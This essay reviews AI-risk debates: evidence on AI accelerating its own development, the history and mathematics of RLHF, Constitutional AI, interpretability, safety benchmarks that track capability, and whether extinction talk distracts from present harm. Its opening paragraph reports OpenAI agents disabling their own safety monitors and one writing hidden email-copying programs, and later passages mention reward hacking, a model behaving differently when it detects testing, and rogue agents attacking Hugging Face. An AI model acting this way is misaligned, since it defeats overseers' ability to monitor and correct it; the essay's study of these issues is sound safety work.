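El Louadi's claim about misalignment still holds as he worded it, because the misalignment killed nobody and OpenAI's repeat of the test suggests that much of it was tractable. However, only a catastrophe could refute a claim worded that way. He also stated that rates of catastrophic failure had been falling by orders of magnitude every year, but he gave no measurements, and later events give the statement little support. In October two OpenAI agents switched off or removed monitoring during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), and the company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. In November, according to Hindustan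 Times, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them.

### How far AI is speeding up its own development

On self-improvement, El Louadi supported his claim with two charts. The first shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relation between computing power and loss, so it could not have shown self-improvement even if there had been any. The second compares annual spending on research and development with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

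A better test is to ask how much further improvement each improvement causes. Suppose human researchers produce a gain of 1, and the improved AI then helps to produce a further gain of *r*. That gain produces another of *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies away. With *r* = 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. If *r* stays at 1 or more, the total grows without limit, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Evidence that AI helps to build AI shows only that *r* is above zero. An intelligence explosion requires *r* to reach at least 1 and stay there, which depends on whether further improvement gets harder. Bostrom called this difficulty recalcitrance.

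Kaplan argues in an essay for Persuasion that self-improvement is nothing new. Programmers have long used programs to translate and improve other programs, and he sees instructions in plain English as the natural end of that development. He also holds that nearly every real process reaches a steady state where no further improvement is possible. That may well be true of AI, but the level at which it settles matters. Suppose each gain is *r* times the previous one, and *r* starts at 2 and halves at each step. The gains are then 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.25 and almost nothing after that. The process levels off, but only after the gains add up to more than six times the first one.

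Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also wrote that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was "not inevitable". Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* ("Artificial intelligence is making its own descendants"), describes a later attempt to measure how much research Claude, the company's model, was doing. Claude agents searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research and development activities. Other agents investigated how staff had carried them out and rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale, from none to full autonomy.

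By this measure, Claude led about 1% of the activities in March 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it did most of the work while a person supervised. None of the activities was fully autonomous. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own model as the judge. The share of activities, like lines of code, is also a poor guide to the share of progress, because one good idea may contribute more than a thousand routine experiments.

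Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. After investigating the company's research for 11 weeks, METR reached a different result in a report published on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main estimate was that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı* ("AI models have begun to train themselves faster") gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated about 80% of it could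 be due to greater use of AI in research and development.

We can use these figures for a very rough estimate of *r*. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. As a share of the present pace, that is

0.72 / 1.9 = 0.38

If *r* is 0.38, the feedback would multiply the researchers' own progress by 1.6 and then die away. The ends of METR's confidence interval give values of *r* of about 0.27 and 0.51. This calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025 and that the feedback has already run its course, and both assumptions probably lead it to underestimate *r*. METR also found that AI's contribution was growing over time, so a single value may soon be out of date. A step on an index of benchmarks has no natural size, so the pace of progress on the index could double without anything else doubling.

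What Anthropic's staff report about themselves is far more dramatic. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. TRT Haber notes METR's warning that this is not firm evidence. But even if the figure were accurate, it would not imply progress 12 times as fast, because some parts of research may not speed up at all. If a share *s* of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

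1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/12)

With *s* at 52%, the result is 1.9. A huge improvement in half of the work is compatible with this modest overall figure because the other half limits the total gain. But METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, and AI may take over more of the remaining work.

Machines now help to design better machines, as Good predicted. Kaplan's history of programming languages would also lead one to expect some of this, since better tools usually help people make better tools. The distinctive prediction is that machines will do this work without people and that each gain will then lead to further gains. METR reported that human researchers remained in charge, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Two forecasts of such automation come from people whose companies build the models. Vlădescu reports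 that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, used to expect AI that builds itself by the end of 2028 and now thinks 2027 more likely. According to Common Dreams, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research.

El Louadi's first claim is therefore still true if self-improvement has to be autonomous as well as sustained. His explanation of progress looks weaker. He argued that companies were simply buying better models with more money and computing power, but METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

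## Techniques that came from concern about superintelligence

AI models are now useful for building their successors partly because they follow instructions, which base models do not do reliably. Developers trained them to do this largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and several of the people who developed RLHF were worried about superintelligence.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

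Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, had been writing since 2015 about training AI on human judgements. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) writes that the simplest plausible way he saw to align a powerful system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to produce highly rated actions. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell which actions are good. He wanted to study more elaborate versions, but before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He intended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to show them that it could be done.

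The original paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), combines this motive with an ordinary engineering one. It begins with the difficulty of writing a reward function for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where a rough attempt can lead to reward hacking. It then connects this difficulty with concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two other works. But a roboticist who had never heard of Bostrom would face the same difficulty.

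In their version of the method, a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a network acting in a simulated world and picks the better one, and the reward model learns from these choices. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

The team also tested tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced results nearly as good as training on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In a driving game the system did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In *Q\*bert* it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Five thousand comparisons took raters about five hours, which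 would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. These figures were good evidence against the view of some researchers that human judgements were too expensive.

In one variation, a program stood in for the human raters and gave all its feedback at the start of training. The learned reward was only partly right, and the system exploited its errors. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

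### How comparisons become scores

A person who compares two answers only says which is better, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each answer. Christiano and colleagues got scores from comparisons by using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise comparisons. In this formula, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. The probability is 73% if A's score is 1 higher than B's and 88% if it is 2 higher. Elo ratings in chess work the same way.

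The reward model is trained with the same loss as a language model, with the person's choice in place of the correct next word. If the model scored A 1 point higher than B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent moves the two scores closer together.

The formula also predicts comparisons that nobody has made. A lead of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the odds that a person prefers A to C are

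2.72 × 2.72 = 7.4 to 1

or 88%. This only works if preferences are consistent. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, a single score can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The score also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A and the other 40% always prefer B. The best-fitting lead for A is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

which is what the reward model would also learn from raters who all found the choice difficult. A system that simply maximises the score will give everyone A, so 40% of people will never get the answer they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whose judgements developers collect and how they combine them.

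Researchers had trained machines on human judgements well before 2017, and none of that earlier work depended on a view about superintelligence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the approach to TAMER, a system published in 2008 in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on learning from ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as 2012 work by Riad Akrour and others. The earlier systems handled much simpler problems, often with features that researchers had picked by hand. The 2017 team's main contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks.

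### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models straight away, but a prototype in mid-2017 looked too weak to pursue. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano later ran the team, then left OpenAI in 2021. That December, Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast episode about why advanced AI might pose an existential risk.

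In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned the method into a product. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of many other requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons (9 × 8 / 2), so this was an efficient way to collect data. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the language model further, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. They called the result InstructGPT.

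The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have used only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The last stage of training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), while GPT-3 had taken 3,640. With less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI made the model more useful than it would have by making it a hundred times larger.

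The results on safety were weaker. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests Ouyang and colleagues used, and when told to be as biased as possible, it gave more toxic answers than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It had learned to do what users asked, even when they asked for something harmful. It was also trained on the judgments of a small group of people who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

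Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as part of a programme to align future systems. Citing Bostrom, they admit that by working on current models they weren't facing "alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". They accepted this limitation because current models let them find out quickly what worked.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, in November 2022. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* sets out the standard recipe, which still includes the 1952 formula. Developers usually train the model against the fitted scores with the PPO algorithm or a variant such as GRPO. With a newer method, DPO, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

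### Would RLHF have arrived anyway?

Christiano thinks RLHF would have been developed without concern about superintelligence, because the commercial reasons for developing it grew stronger as language models improved. The history mostly supports him. Only a year after the 2017 paper, other researchers published a version of TAMER that used neural networks. Ouyang and colleagues also cite several groups that had used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems by 2019. The five years between Akrour's algorithm and the 2017 paper are evidence against his view. Concern about superintelligence probably brought RLHF forward by a few years at most, and the assistants of 2026 would very likely have used it anyway.

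Without RLHF, companies could still have sold assistants trained only to imitate good answers. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model trained this way about 73% of the time, so these assistants would have been noticeably worse but usable.

The concern may have had a larger effect on pre-training. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, describes himself on his website as a co-inventor of RLHF and says that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He has said that the whole reason for scaling those models was that smaller ones weren't intelligent enough for RLHF. If he is right, people who were worried about advanced AI helped produce large language models as well as the method used to make them follow instructions. But this is one participant's memory, and OpenAI had many other reasons to build larger models.

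### Constitutional AI and interpretability

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022. Its researchers wanted ways to supervise AI that would still work when models matched or exceeded people at some tasks, and they proposed using AI for part of the supervision. If a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, for example, the model drafts an answer, criticises it according to a written principle, such as respect for privacy, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons in RLHF.

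Anthropic uses a written constitution in training its Claude models, and published a much longer one in January 2026. It developed the method partly with future systems in mind, but the method also saves money, because a model can compare answers far more cheaply than a contractor can. Once RLHF existed, somebody would probably have tried the method for the savings alone.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network. Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an interview with two of the company's founders, opens with their view that large models can be "unpredictable, unreliable, and opaque". Researchers who worry about deceptive alignment have a special reason to want to look inside a model, since its behaviour may not reveal its goals. One common method takes the list of numbers *x* that describes a layer's activity at one moment and tries to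 rebuild it from a few patterns *d*ᵢ, each with a strength *a*ᵢ. Training chooses the patterns and strengths that minimise

|*x* − Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + λ Σ |*a*ᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the patterns rebuild the activity. The second penalises the use of many patterns at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then look for what each pattern responds to, such as a place name or a mistake in a program.

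This method also has an older source, a similar calculation that the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain how the brain might represent images. But few people without a safety motive would have spent so much effort applying the method to language models. Interpretability has mostly contributed to checks on products. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns that were active when the model recognised a test, and in some cases it then behaved worse. Suppressing these patterns checks more directly than any test of behaviour alone for the problem that Ngo and colleagues described, in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is being watched.

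### What a successful method confirms

In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down large amounts of urine, trying to make gold, and discovered phosphorus. Phosphorus proved useful, but the discovery was not evidence for alchemy. Similarly, InstructGPT's success would support the theory of superintelligence only if the theory made that success more likely. A statistician with no opinion about superintelligence could have predicted that a network would learn to produce answers people rate highly. If the success was 90% likely whether or not the theory was true, someone who gave the theory a 30% chance beforehand should still give it 30%.

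RLHF may even count slightly against the older picture of a machine that takes wishes literally, because InstructGPT acted on many preferences that nobody had written down as rules. Christiano predicted more specifically that the method would fail when people couldn't judge the results. InstructGPT did not test this, since a contractor can usually tell whether a short story or a summary is good. We learn more about the theory behind RLHF from its failures than from its successes. The claw that only seemed to be holding a ball, for example, is much better evidence for Christiano's prediction, because it fooled the raters.

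### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen agrees that RLHF worked, but thinks its success may have made the world more dangerous. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept, and ChatGPT's popularity helped to start an expensive race towards superintelligence. He expects this to happen repeatedly, as better alignment makes each more powerful generation of models acceptable as a product. Armies and criminals can also adapt the same techniques to their own purposes. Controlling a superintelligence would not keep people safe if the knowledge it gave them was dangerous enough.

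He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but won't win races if the swimmer trains nothing else. He would rather see people strengthen institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

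Christiano answered an earlier form of this objection in 2023. He argued that RLHF had so far made little difference to companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have left people unaware of how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He added that researchers need a basic method that works before they can study how it fails.

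In the discussion under Christiano's essay, a critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the resulting investment had brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Neither had much data. Even the critic's estimate is under four months, so Nielsen's case depends on many contributions of this kind adding up. Amodei's account of why OpenAI built larger models suggests that RLHF was not the only such contribution.

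Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens the case for having developed it early. If someone else would have done so a year later, the early work did little harm but also brought only a year of benefit. Christiano replies that the extra time let researchers start sooner on harder problems. Whether that benefit outweighed the harm depends on how much they learned in that time, which nobody has measured.

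### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers can test part of Nielsen's complaint by checking whether a supposed measure of safety rises simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this for a large set of safety benchmarks. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

First they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and gave each test the same average and spread. They then found the single combination of tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, much like the common factor that Alexander cites, and each model's position on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched.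 If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and by 0 for the other, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For comparison, the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 0.815.

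| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's rules | −31.4% |
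| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The MT-Bench figure matters most for RLHF, because RLHF trains a model to please people. A company can raise that score by building a larger model, without making anything safer. But human feedback can also improve ratings without a larger model, since the small InstructGPT model beat one more than a hundred times its size. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF is just another way of adding capability. Christiano himself rejected any loose association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

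Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research", although they think speculation can help to identify possible dangers. They argue that verbal reasoning is a poor guide to which benchmarks will track capability. However, they wrote the verbal arguments on both sides themselves and didn't ask alignment theorists to predict the correlations, so this was hardly a fair test of the theorists. They also found that the opposite approach, fixing whatever faults current models have, often led researchers to benchmarks that track capability too. They advise anyone who publishes a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which is sound advice whether or not they are right about alignment theory.

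Later studies support the broad finding that safety scores often measure different things. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused nine benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' data that were not tied to capability, and found that many had little correlation with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, reports that capability tests with the same label consistently rank the same models highest, while tests labelled "refusal" or "bias" often don't. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because "bias" may refer to several different problems.

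*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with all such correlations. It found an apparent trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour by other agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. If two rankings are unrelated, chance alone typically produces a positive or negative correlation of about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.20 for Ren and colleagues' 26. Their correlations of around 80% are much too large to be chance, but the −31.4% for jailbreaks could easily be.

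## Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that concern about existential risk reduces attention to present harm, meaning the damage that AI systems in use already cause. A researcher who spends a month designing safety tests for deceptive machines can't spend that month designing tests for unfair loan decisions, and legislators, journalists and charities face similar choices. The hypothesis could be true even if every argument about superintelligence were sound, because people can neglect one real danger while they worry about another.

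### The critics' case

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

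DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, which attributes harm to the people and companies that deploy automated systems. It therefore asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

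James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, made the case at greater length in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025. The neglected people in his essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and content moderators who watch scenes of abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them out. He writes that such realities "dissolve into background noise" when people debate whether a future machine will kill everyone. He allows that Yudkowsky and others clarified questions of control that later helped people write AI policy.

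The argument revived in September 2026, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and put the probability at about 10%. The science writer Philip Ball replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) and again in an essay for Prospect. Ball accepts that AI could destroy jobs, spread disinformation and perhaps help someone make a biological weapon, but points out that none of these dangers requires a machine powerful enough to replace humanity. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who thinks that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" give up on governing the technology that already exists.

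These critics combine claims that need different evidence. They say that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harm, and that it gives AI companies more influence over the rules they have to follow. Some add that the expectation of superintelligence is a religious belief in technical language. The last two claims could be true even if the first were false, since a company could gain influence over a law while public concern about present harm was growing, and a belief with religious roots might not distract anyone.

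### Shares and amounts

Attention to present harm can shrink as a share of the total while growing in amount. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories a month about AI, all of them about present harm. Then fear of extinction makes AI a bigger subject. The number of stories grows by a factor of *g*, and a share *s* of them are about extinction. The number about present harm is now

100 × *g* × (1 − *s*)

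If coverage of AI doubles from 100 stories, all about present harm, to 200, and 40% of those are about extinction, 120 stories are still about present harm, which is more than before. If coverage grows only to 150 stories with the same split, the number about present harm falls to 90. Distraction is therefore most plausible where the total can hardly grow, such as the hours in a parliamentary session or the staff of a regulator.

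O'Sullivan writes mostly about shares, saying that attention, resources and regulation increasingly "orient" towards the hypothetical danger, while his opponents mostly cite amounts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on a 2023 review by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding and that Google searches related to AI ethics had grown or held steady. Both sides could be right. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, so an ethics organisation with a steady budget had a far larger industry to watch. That is a reason to increase its budget, but it does not show that talk of extinction kept the budget down.

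News coverage might provide a better test, because talk of extinction has come and gone. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported that people had dropped the subject and were using AI for work and planning birthday parties. In September, O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, found extinction in the headlines of *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. If talk of extinction crowds out other subjects, stories about faulty benefit systems or biased hiring software should have been more common in the quiet period and rarer in September. But both pieces give impressions rather than counts of stories. A count would also have to allow for the attack on Hugging Face, which probably increased AI coverage of every kind.

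### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

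Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few introductory lines. Others read five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each kind of harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

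Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, tests at the usual 5% level would still produce

69 × 0.05 = 3.45

apparent effects on average. They therefore also reported P values adjusted for the number of tests. A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines.

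| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
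| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants still rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm.

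The exception is the second study, in which people who read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harm would be 0.42 points smaller. The third study did not repeat this result. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true change there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. The difference between the studies may be due to chance, to the British participants, or to the second study having people rate only one statement of each kind. The paper's title is a little stronger than this measure supports. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

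Narayanan wrote in response to the paper that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had not supported the hypothesis in either case.

The experiments cannot settle the matter for policy. Participants saw only five headlines and the control group saw none, so the comparison measures the effect of adding news about extinction. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about a wrongly cancelled benefit, and the experiments did not test that kind of replacement. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the literature and similarly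 treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have left a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used a method that forces people to choose. They wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question displayed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. With 15 questions each, a respondent saw a given message about

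15 × 4 / 18 = 3.3

times, and a given theme about ten times. In the simplest way of scoring such a test, the analyst subtracts the number of "least" choices from the number of "most" choices and divides by the number of appearances. If a respondent saw a theme ten times, picked it once as most compelling and four times as least, it would score −0.3.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often found least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

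A low score does not mean that people dismiss the danger. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero, and some theme has to come last even if respondents care about all six. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The result gives the critics little support either, because inequality also scored low, and much of the fear about jobs concerns the future. People do not seem to dismiss catastrophic risks in general, since weapons of mass destruction scored higher than both inequality and mental health.

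Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from other research, and the message test did not compare them. The test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned, and the team works for organisations that want the public to demand stricter rules.

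A warning about extinction that persuades few people probably draws little public attention away from other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues advise people who fear extinction to campaign on jobs and children instead. If campaigners follow this advice, concern about extinction could bring more attention to present harm, although they might still favour laws aimed at the more distant danger.

About 10,000 people surveyed in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. The researchers argue that when a subject matters little to voters, officials and powerful institutions largely decide the policy. If so, we can learn little about the people who write the rules from the reassuring evidence about public opinion.

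### Who gains influence over the rules

O'Sullivan thinks that executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman benefit from warning about their own products. In his view, the warnings let them present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build a dangerous machine, a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way whenever it conflicts with profit. The episode shows that the board had less power than its formal role suggested. But because the dismissal was about Altman's candour, it is weak evidence on whether warnings about extinction help a company.

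In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that lets people pass on responsibility until it disappears. Like Kaplan, she thinks the story of rogue agents attacking Hugging Face diverted attention from what OpenAI had done. That may be true of some of the coverage, but OpenAI admitted to the security failures in its own account, so interest in the agents did not keep those failures secret. Houser also says the alarm got lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with a stalled bipartisan safety bill in Congress and new proposals in states and cities.

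Swoboda and colleagues take the argument apart more systematically. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies frame public debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on future systems.

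Another premise is that talk with these effects distracts from real harm. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The best replies from Swoboda and colleagues concern causes. Investment rose after ChatGPT, and the product's popularity explains that more simply than a fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also had plenty of influence, and they usually played down the dangers of their industries. Academics, politicians and campaigners, as well as executives, signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Swoboda and colleagues also think that deliberately frightening the public would be risky for a company, since frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

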